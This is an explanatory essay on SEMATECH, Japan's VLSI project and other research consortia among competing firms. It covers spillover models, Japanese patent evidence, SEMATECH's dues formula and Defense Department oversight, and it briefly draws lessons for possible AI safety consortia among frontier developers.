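# SEMATECH and other government–industry research consortia as precedents for AI safety consortia

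## Research consortia among competing firms: the idea and the main cases

A research consortium is an organisation through which several competing firms fund and share a research programme, often with government money, while continuing to compete in the market. Since the 1970s, governments in Japan, the United States and Europe have helped fund such consortia, usually in industries where they feared that foreign producers were pulling ahead. The American example that later planners most often cite is SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". US chipmakers founded it in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods, and the Defense Department matched their contributions until 1996.

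### Why rivals would pay for research together

The economic case for consortia begins with the fact that a firm keeps only part of the value of the research it pays for, because competitors learn from it. They take the new product apart, hire the engineers who built it, or buy the improved machine from the same supplier. Economists call this benefit to other firms a spillover. Appropriability is the extent to which a firm can keep the gains from its own research. Where it is low, a firm may sensibly turn down research that would be worth doing for the industry as a whole.

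Suppose a better way of cleaning silicon wafers would cost $12 million to develop. It would save the developer $8 million, and five competitors would copy it and save $4 million each. The six firms together would save $28 million, yet no single firm will spend $12 million to save $8 million. If all six form a consortium and split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and comes out ahead. But a firm that stays out can still copy the result and save $4 million without paying anything. A consortium can get the research done, but it has to deal with free-riding, in which firms benefit from research that others pay for while contributing little or nothing.

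Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, looked for this pattern in the chip industry on behalf of the Congressional Budget Office. He drew on a study which found that innovators lost their market lead in about two-thirds of cases when a new chip was a modest step beyond the last one, as the first 64K memory chip was, but kept it in three-quarters of cases when the chip was radically new. Chipmakers therefore had good reason to spend on novel designs and little reason to spend on factory methods that everyone could borrow. Of the roughly $2 billion a year that US chipmakers spent on research, only $200 million to $300 million went to manufacturing. The makers of factory equipment spent another $500 million, but there were about 700 of them, most had sales under $20 million, and firms of that size could hardly wait ten years for a return.

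All this fits the theory but does not prove it, because firms whose managers cared more about design than about factories would have spent their money in much the same way. Webre also reported that industrial research returns, on average, about twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it, but he cautioned that the average is hard to apply to any one programme.

### What "pre-competitive" means

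Pre-competitive research is research whose results competing firms are willing to share because they still compete on the products built from them. Whether a project counts as pre-competitive depends at least as much on who the consortium's members are and what they have agreed to as on the research itself. The term can mislead, because it suggests a stage of science before competition that an expert could identify by looking at the project alone.

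The same research project can be pre-competitive for one group of firms and fully competitive for another. Two chipmakers both use machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, so both gain if the machines work better. For the companies that build those machines, research on them is central to how they compete with each other.

The line between shared and competitive work can also move. SEMATECH's planners first considered commercial production but dropped it. Webre noted that supporters could then argue that a 1984 law easing antitrust limits on joint research covered the venture. Once the members began to talk, many discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for Congress and reviewed SEMATECH every year.) The science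 had not changed, but the companies had learned that some of their secrets were not worth keeping from one another.

GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) reports the federal advisory council's view that SEMATECH's goals had to be far enough from the finished product for members to cooperate, yet close enough to be of practical use within a commercially meaningful time. These two requirements are in tension, and members have to agree on a balance.

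### Japan's VLSI project

Five Japanese electronics companies had already made an agreement of this kind. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, together with two of their joint ventures, ran a research association to develop techniques for very large scale integration (VLSI), the packing of great numbers of components onto one chip. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) put the cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion.

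About 100 researchers from the five rivals worked together in one laboratory, on premises leased from NEC. The project's organisers designated its research themes as "non-competition fields", in METI's translation. Yasuo Tarui, the government scientist who directed the laboratory, later attributed its success partly to that choice of themes. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the laboratory worked on fundamental problems common to all the firms, such as forming very fine circuit features and producing better crystals. It left out design techniques because they were too close to the firms' products. Tarui also credited the fact that people who worked full time under one roof came to feel like old classmates.

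Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. METI gives the project too much credit by presenting this rise as a result of it. Japanese chipmakers were also building factories rapidly at the time. Their capital spending was about a third of the American level in 1979 but exceeded it by the mid-1980s, according to figures Webre reported. They also belonged to large electronics groups that bought much of their output. The project still impressed American executives and officials, and Webre described SEMATECH as patterned on it.

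### The founding of SEMATECH

By Webre's figures, US-owned firms' share of the world's integrated circuit production fell from three-quarters in 1975 to 55% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from 15% to 40%. In the standard memory chips known as DRAMs, the US share of open-market production fell from over three-quarters to less than one-quarter in about a decade.

At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that American production lines had finished 80% to 90% of the wafers they started, while Japanese lines had finished 98%. He said Japanese plants had also produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

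Webre was less alarmed, noting that about two-thirds of the fall in US output in 1985 came from a worldwide slump in demand and that American firms still led in the more advanced microprocessors. He also pointed out that US firms could buy most of the machines their competitors used. The Japanese got more out of them, for instance by running two shifts and using the third for servicing and recalibration, while American plants reportedly ran a machine until it needed repair. Research was not the obvious way to close the part of the gap that came from how firms used their machines.

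The military was also worried, because US strategy relied on having fewer but more advanced weapons than the Soviet Union. In December 1985 a senior Pentagon official asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study the department's dependence on foreign chips. The board's task force reported in February 1987. It compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found that Japanese companies led in 12, US companies led in 5, and the two were roughly equal in the other 8. The task force concluded that losing leadership in manufacturing would seriously impair national defence, and it backed an industry-wide manufacturing consortium.

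By then, chipmakers were reaching the same conclusion, with some reluctance. Moore recalled that the industry had wanted the government only as a customer. Operation Leapfrog, an earlier attempt to cooperate without the government, had failed when business boomed in 1983 and 1984. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor pressed other chipmakers to try again, and in September 1986 their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, set up a task force to design the consortium. The companies incorporated SEMATECH as a non-profit corporation in August 1987.

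Congress had to decide whether to help fund the consortium. Webre, whose office makes no recommendations, listed the public benefits that might justify the money: a stronger technological base for defence, spillovers within the chip industry, and cheaper electronics for everyone else. He also listed the risks that foreign producers might pick up the results, that members might use their meetings to collude, and that the industry might unite behind the wrong research agenda.

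In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to take part in SEMATECH. The planned budget was about $200 million a year for five years. The department would contribute $100 million a year, and the members, whose dues depended on their chip sales, would provide at least half of the total. Some officials had doubted that a military department should fund research with commercial aims. Others told GAO that the department was chosen partly because no civilian agency could spare $100 million a year. Clark McFadden, the lawyer who chaired the discussion of SEMATECH at the National Research Council's symposium, thought it unlikely that the companies would have formed the consortium without the government. He said federal involvement made most of them feel that they could not risk being left out.

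Histories of SEMATECH give either 13 or 14 founding members because 13 companies belonged in 1987 and 14 in 1988. GAO's 1989 list has all 14: Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity. Some, like Intel and Motorola, sold chips on the open market, while others, like IBM and Digital, made them mainly for their own computers. Their stated goal was to match Japanese manufacturing technology by 1992 and overtake it by 1993.

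### From Austin to Albany

SEMATECH lasted 28 years, and for fewer than ten of them did it have federal matching money.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | SEMATECH chooses Austin, Texas, as its home, grows from 40 staff to 400 and opens a fabrication plant there in November. |
| 1989 | The members shift money from manufacturing methods towards strengthening US equipment suppliers. |
| 1991 | Management regroups the technical divisions around major research programmes and removes a layer of managers. |
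| 1992 | The original five years of federal funding end, and the government extends its support. |
| 1996 | Federal matching ends. Foreign chipmakers, among them Philips, Hyundai and Taiwan's TSMC, begin to join what becomes International SEMATECH. |
| 2003 | The consortium forms a partnership with the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York. |
| 2007 | Headquarters move from Austin to Albany, with money from New York State. |
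| 2015 | The State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbs what remains. |

SEMATECH's members ended the federal funding themselves. By Moore's account, they decided it was no longer appropriate to ask for it, to the surprise of people in Washington, who were used to programmes that went on indefinitely. By then the government had spent about $850 million. American chipmakers had meanwhile won back much of their lost market share, but economists still disagree about how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH.

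### Other consortia

The chipmakers' trade association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982, before SEMATECH existed, to pool company money for university research. This is a lighter form of cooperation because members can share what professors discover without sending their engineers to work beside a competitor's. SRC lent SEMATECH its first temporary staff in 1987 and still operates.

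Computer and chip companies had by then also formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which was already in Austin when SEMATECH arrived. These were the large cases in a wider trend. Webre counted 59 joint research ventures that companies had registered with the Justice Department since January 1985, some with only two partners and a single problem to solve.

Carmakers later joined similar consortia. In 1991 the Department of Energy joined the Advanced Battery Consortium, which had a four-year budget of $260 million for work on electric-car batteries. In 1993 the federal government and Detroit's three big manufacturers started the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles (PNGV) to develop a highly fuel-efficient family car.

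A speaker told the National Research Council that Japanese chip companies did almost no joint research in the 1980s but resumed it in the 1990s, partly because they admired SEMATECH. According to the National Academies, chipmakers created one of the new Japanese consortia, Selete, in 1996 as a joint company without direct government funding. The government paid the whole cost of another, ASET, which worked on later generations of equipment and chips. In Europe, companies and governments shared the cost of a multinational programme called MEDEA.

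Within two years of SEMATECH's founding, American firms interested in high-definition television and superconductors were citing it as a model. GAO advised caution because it was too early to know whether SEMATECH would succeed, and because each industry's goals should determine the structure of its consortium. When Congress provided for a National Semiconductor Technology Center in 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also looked to SEMATECH for guidance in *Implementing the CHIPS Act*.

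People concerned with AI safety study these consortia because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, are in much the same position as the firms in the wafer example. They compete hard with one another but face many of the same safety problems. Each needs to know, for instance, whether a model that behaves well under test will behave well in use. A company that paid to develop a reliable way of finding out would keep only part of the benefit, because the method would also help other developers and the public. An important difference is that SEMATECH's members joined to win back customers from a foreign competitor, whereas a safety consortium would not obviously offer its members any such reward. Developers would also have to bargain over what counts as pre-competitive, because some methods that make a model safer also make it a better product.

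## When cooperation raises research spending: theory and Japanese evidence

The six chipmakers in the wafer example faced a yes-or-no choice about a single project. Most research decisions are about how much to spend, and cooperation can raise or lower that amount. Rivals who plan their research together may spend more, because each now takes into account how its research benefits the others. They may also spend less, because a firm does research partly to take sales from its competitors, and that reason disappears once they are partners maximising their combined profit.

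Which effect is stronger depends on how much of each firm's research would reach the others anyway. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin worked this out for the simplest case, an industry with two firms.

### The d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model

The two firms, i and j, sell identical products. They first choose how much research to do. Then, knowing how much research both have done, they choose how much to produce. The symbols are:

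- xᵢ is firm i's research, measured by how much it takes off the firm's own cost of making one unit.
- β is the spillover, the share of that saving which the other firm gets for nothing. It lies between 0 and 1.
- A is the cost of making one unit before any research, so firm i's unit cost after research is A − xᵢ − βxⱼ.
- γ sets the price of research. An amount x costs γx²/2, so doubling the research quadruples the bill.
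- qᵢ is firm i's output, and Q is the output of both firms together.
- a and b describe demand. The market price is a − bQ, so a is the price at which customers stop buying altogether and b is the fall in price for each extra unit sold.

Firm i's profit is its sales revenue minus its production and research costs:

(a − bQ)qᵢ − (A − xᵢ − βxⱼ)qᵢ − γxᵢ²/2

It is easiest to solve the model from the end. Once the research is done, each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other firm produces. This leads to

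qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The last term, 2β − 1, determines whether firm j's research helps or hurts firm i. A firm sells more when its own costs fall and less when its rival's costs fall, and a change in its own costs has twice the effect. Firm j's research lowers firm j's costs by xⱼ and firm i's by βxⱼ, so the net effect on firm i is proportional to 2β − 1. Firm i therefore loses from its rival's research if β is below one half and gains if β is above one half, because its own savings then outweigh the effect of facing a stronger competitor.

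Now go back to the research stage. If the firms compete there too, each thinks only of its own profit, and an extra unit of research raises its own output in proportion to 2 − β. Both end up choosing

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they cooperate on research, they choose the amount that maximises their combined profit, but they still compete over output. Each unit of research now counts for what it does to both firms, which is (2 − β) + (2β − 1), or 1 + β. They choose

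x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The only change is that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. Because 1 + β is larger than 2 − β only when β exceeds 0.5, cooperation raises research above that point and lowers it below.

The table gives the results for a small and a large spillover when a − A = 9, b = 1 and γ = 2. It includes another case from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in which the firms also set their output together, as a cartel would.

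| | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on research and output | 2.37 | 7.89 | 1.58 | 7.89 |
| Cooperate on research only | 1.43 | 7.14 | 2.81 | 9.38 |
| Cooperate on research and output | 1.65 | 5.49 | 3.40 | 7.56 |

Cooperating on research cuts each firm's research by about 40% with the small spillover but raises it by nearly 80% with the large one. In the second case, customers also get more output at a lower price.

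Cooperating on research raises the firms' profits in both cases. At β = 0.2, each firm's profit rises from 9.97 to 10.71, even though the firms do less research and the price rises by 0.75. At β = 0.8, profit rises from 13.09 to 14.06 and the price falls by 1.48. Companies' eagerness to form a consortium is therefore not evidence that it will increase research.

The bottom row of the table shows why antitrust authorities care whether cooperation extends beyond research. At β = 0.8, firms that also fix their output do the most research, because they keep more of what it earns, but they sell less than if they had never cooperated. Even they do less research than would be best for society, including customers. At β = 0.2, the best amount for society is 4.22 per firm, and none of the three arrangements comes close.

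The 1988 article contains a misprinted inequality that led to a wrong ranking for small spillovers. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected the ranking to show that when the spillover parameter β is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and production do the most research. They added that pre-competitive research tends to spill over more than work on a specific product, and that standardised products make it easier to use a competitor's results. β is also higher between partners than between firms with no agreement, and it reaches 1 if partners share everything, for instance by merging their laboratories. Anyone applying the model to a new field, such as AI safety research, must first judge how large β is.

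### Sharing the results without agreeing on the bill

A consortium can coordinate how much its members spend on research, and it can also share the results with all of them. The cooperating firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model only coordinate their spending. The distinction between coordinating and sharing later became the basis of two competing accounts of SEMATECH, the commitment and sharing hypotheses.

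In 1992 Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared the possible combinations of sharing results and coordinating funding by their effect on effective research, meaning a firm's own research plus whatever it gets from others. According to Flamm and Wang's summary in *SEMATECH Revisited*, effective research is highest when members of a joint venture share all results and agree on funding, and lowest when they share all results but each decides separately how much to pay.

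The weights from the two-firm model explain why. A competing firm values its research in proportion to 2 − β, and cooperating firms value theirs in proportion to 1 + β. Full sharing makes β equal to 1. If contributions are voluntary, the weight then falls to its minimum of 1, because each firm's spending helps its rival as much as itself. If the members set contributions jointly, the weight rises to its maximum of 2.

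In the example, with full sharing and voluntary funding, each firm does 1.29 units of research and can use 2.57, counting its partner's. This is less than the 2.84 each could use without cooperation. With full sharing and joint funding, each can use 7.20.

The top of the ranking depends less on the model's assumptions than the bottom does. Kamien, Muller and Zang assumed that spillovers apply to the money spent on research, while d'Aspremont and Jacquemin applied them to the resulting cost savings. Under the second assumption, firms that coordinate without sharing results can do worse than a voluntary venture, in which firms pool results but each chooses its own funding. At β = 0.2, each coordinating firm would have only 1.71 units to use. In both models, though, a voluntary venture produces less effective research than no venture at all.

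This does not mean that the whole industry should join one venture. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) found circumstances in which splitting the industry into rival ventures lowers product prices, and concluded that exactly two ventures would then be best.

### What the models leave out

Flamm and Wang point out that neither of these idealised ventures closely resembles SEMATECH. The models assume that every firm in the industry joins, so no firm is left outside to free-ride, whereas SEMATECH included only part of the industry.

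The models also leave out government. When a government matches the members' money, each member's dollar buys two dollars of research. Flamm and Wang note that this could push β above 1, so that the members together receive more effective research than they paid for. A consortium might then be worth joining for the subsidy alone, whatever its spillovers.

In practice, consortium members also do their own research. They pay for some projects jointly and compete on others in their own laboratories, where they try to prevent leaks. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models both kinds of research together. In its model, the two reinforce each other, and joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are larger. This result is more hopeful than the one obtained by treating joint research as a replacement for private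 research. It also means that a consortium's budget is a poor measure of its effect, since much of that effect may be on members' own research spending.

These models treat β as fixed, but a consortium may change it, because engineers who work beside a competitor's staff for two years will learn things that no agreement covers.

### The Japanese panels

The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe β or the research a firm would have done outside a consortium. Japan offers unusually good evidence because its ministries sponsored consortia in many industries for more than three decades. In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, Mariko Sakakibara describes the records she assembled on 237 of these consortia from 1959 to 1992, with 1,171 participating companies.

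Government policy shaped the data. A 1961 law gave tax advantages to research associations, and the government then cut its subsidies to individual companies, so a firm that wanted substantial support had to join a consortium. The data also lack purely private consortia, because companies often kept them quiet. Executives told Sakakibara that competitors could infer where research was heading just from knowing that a joint project existed.

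Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter used these records for what they called the first large-sample statistical study of the subject. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997, published in a journal in 1998), they compared firms' patents with their research spending and the number of consortia they belonged to. Firms that took part often spent more on research and also got more patents for their money. One additional project a year was associated with 4% to 8% more patents per research dollar.

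D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts this rise in spending when spillovers are large. One would also expect a rise from a subsidy that makes research cheaper, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

The estimate of 4% to 8% is not especially firm. In a supplement, Branstetter and Sakakibara tried other statistical models, one of which put the gain at about 1% and another at about 10%. Good research may also lead to membership, rather than the other way round. To address this, they used each firm's participation in earlier years to predict its current participation, and relied on the predicted part. That works if past participation was partly habit, but less well if ministries had been inviting the same excellent firms all along.

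Sakakibara and Branstetter later repeated their Japanese analysis on American consortia funded by the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program. *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia on Research Productivity* (2002) covers 249 firms, 65 of which had joined at least one consortium. Participation in an additional consortium was associated with nearly 8% more patents that year. They had expected Japan to benefit more, since Japanese engineers seldom changed employers and consortia were one of the few ways for knowledge to travel between companies. The American estimate was similar to the Japanese one, which is mildly reassuring evidence that the benefits don't depend on engineers staying put, although the American data stop in 1995, before most of the projects had finished.

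A company like Hitachi works on hundreds of things besides a given consortium's topic, so its total patents are a poor measure of the consortium's effect. For *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara therefore had Japanese Patent Office officials match each consortium's goals to specific classes of patent. They counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and did the same for comparable firms that had not joined. The study covered consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, with usable data on about 145. To check quality, they also counted US patents, reasoning that a Japanese firm would translate and refile only its more promising ideas.

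In the simpler comparison, which adjusts for each firm's earlier patenting in the consortium's field, members took out roughly 40% to 75% more patents in that field than the comparison firms during the first six years after the consortium began. In the version that comes closest to comparing each firm with itself over time, using US patents, the advantage fell to about 5% but was still statistically significant. The drop suggests that most of the large gap came from the kind of firm that joined.

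In the simpler comparison, the members' lead fell to about 14% in the eighth year and jumped to about 86% in the ninth. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years, and many had a rule that patents arising directly from the joint research belonged to the consortium. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members held back useful discoveries until the consortium ended, then patented them in their own names. If so, the ownership rule gave members a reason to withhold discoveries, although it was meant to guarantee sharing. Branstetter and Sakakibara concede that firms might instead have needed time to build on the joint work.

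### Which consortia did best

Branstetter and Sakakibara also wanted to know which kinds of consortium worked. Using a 1986 model by Michael Katz, they predicted that research would go better where members could learn a lot from each other and worse where they sold competing products. Members that compete expect to have to pass most of their savings on to customers, so they agree to do less research.

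To measure how much members could learn from each other, they compared the members' patent portfolios. Two firms that patent in the same fields in the same proportions score 1, and two with no field in common score 0. If one firm has 30 patents in optics and 40 in lasers, and another has 40 in optics and 30 in lasers, the pair scores 0.96. The average score for a consortium was 0.47. To measure rivalry, they used market data on 591 products to calculate the share of a firm's markets in which it faced another member.

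Members with similar portfolios did better in every version of the analysis. In the comparison across whole consortia, a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity (about 0.21) was associated with roughly 22% more patents. The result held even with controls for unmeasured differences between firms and between consortia.

The evidence on rivalry is much weaker. The same comparison implies about 10% fewer patents for a one-standard-deviation rise in rivalry. In the most demanding version, the effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant, and in a smaller sample it was positive. In their report on the American programme, Sakakibara and Branstetter wrote that putting makers of rival products in one consortium harms its results, a stronger claim than their results support. The Japanese data may not be able to settle the question, because on average a member competed with any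 given fellow member in only 17% of its markets, so there were few consortia of direct competitors.

Consortia that did more basic research had clearly better results. A survey covering 53 consortia asked research managers to rate each project on a scale from basic to applied. A shift of one standard deviation towards basic research on the combined scale was associated with a gain in patenting of about a third. The managers rated the projects at or near their end, so success may have coloured their memories. Still, the result fits the theory well, because basic research spills over more and members are less likely to compete over its results soon.

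Consortia whose members worked under central control, for instance in a common laboratory, did not do measurably better or worse than those whose members worked separately at their own firms. Bigger budgets also had little effect, which Branstetter and Sakakibara take to mean that a consortium's design matters more than its money. But they had to assume that each budget was divided equally among members and years, and errors from that assumption tend to hide a real effect.

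The evidence on which firms make good partners conflicts, and the conflict is unresolved. The patent results suggest that firms with similar technical knowledge do. In separate work on research spending, Sakakibara found that members raised their spending more when their knowledge was diverse. She distinguishes consortia formed to share costs, which suit similar firms, from those formed to share skills, which suit different ones. Perhaps firms have to spend more to learn from unfamiliar partners, and get patents sooner with familiar ones. Similarity of patents is at best a rough proxy for β, and nobody has used it to test whether the effect of cooperation on research spending changes direction at 0.5.

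### How far selection limits the findings

Governments want strong firms in the consortia they fund, and strong firms patent more whether or not they join. Sakakibara calls this selection problem the greatest limitation of research on public technology programmes. The fall in the gap from 40% or more to 5% gives some idea of how much selection can distort results.

Comparing each firm with itself over time controls for lasting differences in quality, but not for the timing of a firm's decision to join. A company that has already decided to move into flat-panel displays will join the display consortium and will also file more display patents, so the data will look as if the consortium caused the increase. The comparison firms help only if they were equally interested in displays and stayed out of the consortium for an unrelated reason.

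Companies sometimes ran private research programmes alongside the joint one. Managers told Branstetter and Sakakibara that they did this when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising. No data exist on how much they spent. If the consortium prompted that spending, cooperation raised research spending, as in the theory, but the extra patents do not show that the research became more productive. If the firms would have spent the money anyway, the patents from that research are wrongly credited to the consortium.

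The firms that joined were also probably the ones with the most to gain. Sakakibara found that companies with strong research and a history of taking part in consortia were more likely to enter new ones. A ministry that required randomly chosen firms to join could therefore expect a gain of less than 5%.

The errors bias the results in different directions. The firm-level figures leave out patents that the consortia themselves held, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. Selection biases the comparisons between types of consortium less, because many companies belonged to several consortia and could be compared across them. The evidence that a given firm did well among technically similar partners is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the average gain. The evidence on basic research is somewhere between the two in strength, because Branstetter and Sakakibara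 could not control for other differences between the basic and applied consortia.

### What managers and American programmes add

Participants in the Japanese consortia were not very enthusiastic about them. In Sakakibara (1997), *Evaluating government-sponsored R&D consortia in Japan*, senior research managers returned 398 questionnaires about projects their companies had joined. The benefits they mentioned were mostly intangible, such as training for researchers and a greater awareness of research in general. They rated the typical project a modest success and did not think consortia had been critical to their competitive position. Sakakibara also found no clear link between the presence of consortia in an industry and that industry's competitiveness. These findings are hard to reconcile with the VLSI project's reputation, but they fit a gain of about 5% quite well.

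In *Collaborative R&D* (1998), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economist David Mowery reviewed two decades of US programmes and found that most industry-led consortia, including SEMATECH, chose work with a horizon of three to five years. Much of it was closer to helping firms adopt technology than to creating it. In theory, consortia should be good at long-range research because they capture spillovers. Mowery's findings and the Japanese results together suggest that companies tend to avoid the kind of research consortia do best when they set the agenda themselves. Mowery thought university partnerships might be better suited to long-range work, though he had little evidence for this.

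He also doubted that consortia save as much duplication as economists suppose. A company needs its own researchers to understand the joint results before it can use them, so it repeats some of the work. Large companies can afford this, but small ones often cannot, and they may get little in return for their membership dues.

Some duplication is still worthwhile, because when a technology is young nobody knows which approach will succeed, and an industry that unites behind a single plan may drop the right one. Mowery credits the American lead in integrated circuits, lasers and recombinant DNA partly to investors who backed many conflicting ideas at once. Kamien and Zang's case for two competing ventures has the same practical implication, but it rests on product prices rather than uncertainty.

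Public funding creates a further conflict, because a government pays for research so that its benefits will spread, while consortium members usually want to keep the results to themselves, at least for a time. Mowery recommended against broad patents and restrictive licences on publicly funded joint research.

Mowery was less sure how the government and the members should split the cost. If companies pay very little, they have no strong reason to insist on research they can use. If they must pay more than about three-quarters, they may stay away or bring only projects they would have done anyway. He found little in economic theory or past programmes to help set the share between those points.

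## Who paid: member dues and government matching funds

SEMATECH's members paid slightly more than half of its costs and the Defense Department paid the rest, a split well within the range Mowery thought workable. The 14 member companies, which varied greatly in size, still had to divide their share among themselves.

### The dues formula

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum therefore applied to firms selling less than $100 million of chips a year, and the maximum to firms selling more than $1.5 billion.

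The table shows the dues that three hypothetical firms would owe. The last column is based on an assumed research budget of 10% of sales, about the average for SEMATECH's members before the consortium began.

| Chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues owed | Dues as a share of sales | Dues as a share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2% | 20% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1% | 10% |
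| $10 billion | $100 million | $15 million | 0.15% | 1.5% |

As a share of sales, the smallest firm pays more than 13 times as much as the largest. If SEMATECH's work saved every firm an amount equal to 1% of its sales, the smallest firm would lose $500,000 a year by being a member, the middle one would break even, and the largest would gain $85 million.

Executives at many smaller chipmakers said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin. One of these companies, Cypress Semiconductor, campaigned against the consortium. Irwin and Klenow add that small firms might have had little influence on the research agenda even if they had joined. Lending staff was expensive for large firms too. Intel put its yearly investment in SEMATECH at about $17 million, which is more than the maximum dues and may include its engineers' time.

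There is a reasonable case for capping dues. The cap limited each company to 7.5% of a $200 million budget. Without it, a $10 billion firm would have owed $100 million, as much as the government paid, and would probably have stayed out or insisted on running the consortium.

The minimum is harder to defend. Charging the firm with $50 million in sales the standard 1% would have cost SEMATECH only $500,000, or 0.25% of its budget. But without a minimum, a firm with $5 million in sales could have had the results of a $200 million programme for $50,000.

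### Why the dues had to be compulsory

Irwin and Klenow use a simple formula for a SEMATECH member's effective research:

Eᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 + λ)θᵢD

- Eᵢ is firm i's effective research.
- Rᵢ is what firm i spends on its own research.
- D is the total of all members' dues.
- λ is the government money that each dollar of dues brings in. It equals 1 when the government matches dues in full.
- θᵢ is the value to firm i of a dollar of SEMATECH's research, compared with a dollar of its own.

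If 14 identical members each pay dues of 1% of their sales, the dues total 14% of one firm's sales, and the government match doubles that to 28%. If each dollar of consortium research is worth θ dollars to each member, a firm pays 1% of its sales for research worth 28θ%, so it gains as long as θ is above 1/28, or about 0.04. Without the match, θ would have to be above 1/14, or about 0.07.

Now suppose that θ is 0.1, so a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth only as much to a firm as ten cents of its own. A firm with $1 billion in sales pays $10 million and receives research that would have cost it $28 million to do alone. But if the firm could choose its own dues, it would cut them, because holding back $1 million would lose it only $200,000 worth of research, even counting the lost match. The other 13 firms would reason the same way, and dues would fall towards zero, although all 14 are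 better off when everyone pays.

A firm would pay voluntarily only if θ were above 0.5. Irwin and Klenow infer that θ was well below 0.36, because at 0.36 SEMATECH's research would have entirely replaced its members' own research, and members still did most of their research themselves. This inference assumes that SEMATECH's research was a substitute for members' own. If it instead made a firm's own research more productive, the firm would have more reason to pay, and the calculation would be more complicated.

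A consortium needs to require a minimum contribution from each member, whatever the others do. SEMATECH did this mainly through its 1% dues rate, and its $1 million minimum mattered only for the smallest firms. Neither rule could stop a company from free-riding by staying out, or by leaving after the required two years' notice.

Whether the consortium also needed government money depends on its purpose. Under the commitment hypothesis, SEMATECH bound its members to research that would mostly benefit others. Firms would be tempted to leave such research to their competitors, so Irwin and Klenow regard the subsidy as crucial to getting them to join. Under the sharing hypothesis, SEMATECH let its members avoid duplicating each other's research, which they had good reason to fund themselves. Both hypotheses can be partly true. A subsidy may also make sense because some of the benefit went to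 American chipmakers that never joined, for instance through better factory equipment that anyone could buy.

### What the Defense Department could control

Congress capped the Defense Department's share at $100 million a year and barred federal, state and local governments from together paying more than half the cost of SEMATECH's research. The statute and the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding* with SEMATECH both include the 50 percent limit. Members therefore could not count a grant from Texas, for example, towards their own half. To draw the full $100 million, they had to raise as much themselves, which would take seven firms paying the maximum dues. Cash dues are also easier to check than the in-kind contributions that carmakers later made to PNGV.

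In return, SEMATECH had to write an annual operating plan in consultation with the Secretary of Defense and a federal advisory council. An independent commercial auditor had to examine its spending every year and report to the Secretary, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. GAO also conducted annual reviews.

Congress also protected the companies' secrets. A section of the statute on GovInfo exempted information the government received from SEMATECH in confidence from freedom-of-information requests, and barred Defense Department staff from disclosing members' trade secrets except as the memorandum allowed. Outsiders could therefore learn more about SEMATECH's spending than about its discoveries.

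The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's sponsor of advanced research, supervised SEMATECH. DARPA's programme manager sat on SEMATECH's board without a vote and attended meetings of its technical advisers. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the memorandum contained no technical targets. SEMATECH received the money as grants, whereas an ordinary defence contract would have tied it to a fixed work programme and milestones.

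DARPA's one strong source of influence was its ability to withhold money. In late spring 1988 it told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose its funding, and Robert Noyce, another of Intel's founders, took the job that summer. DARPA had much less influence over the research. When the members moved money from long-term research to equipment suppliers the following year, DARPA expressed concern, but the change went ahead.

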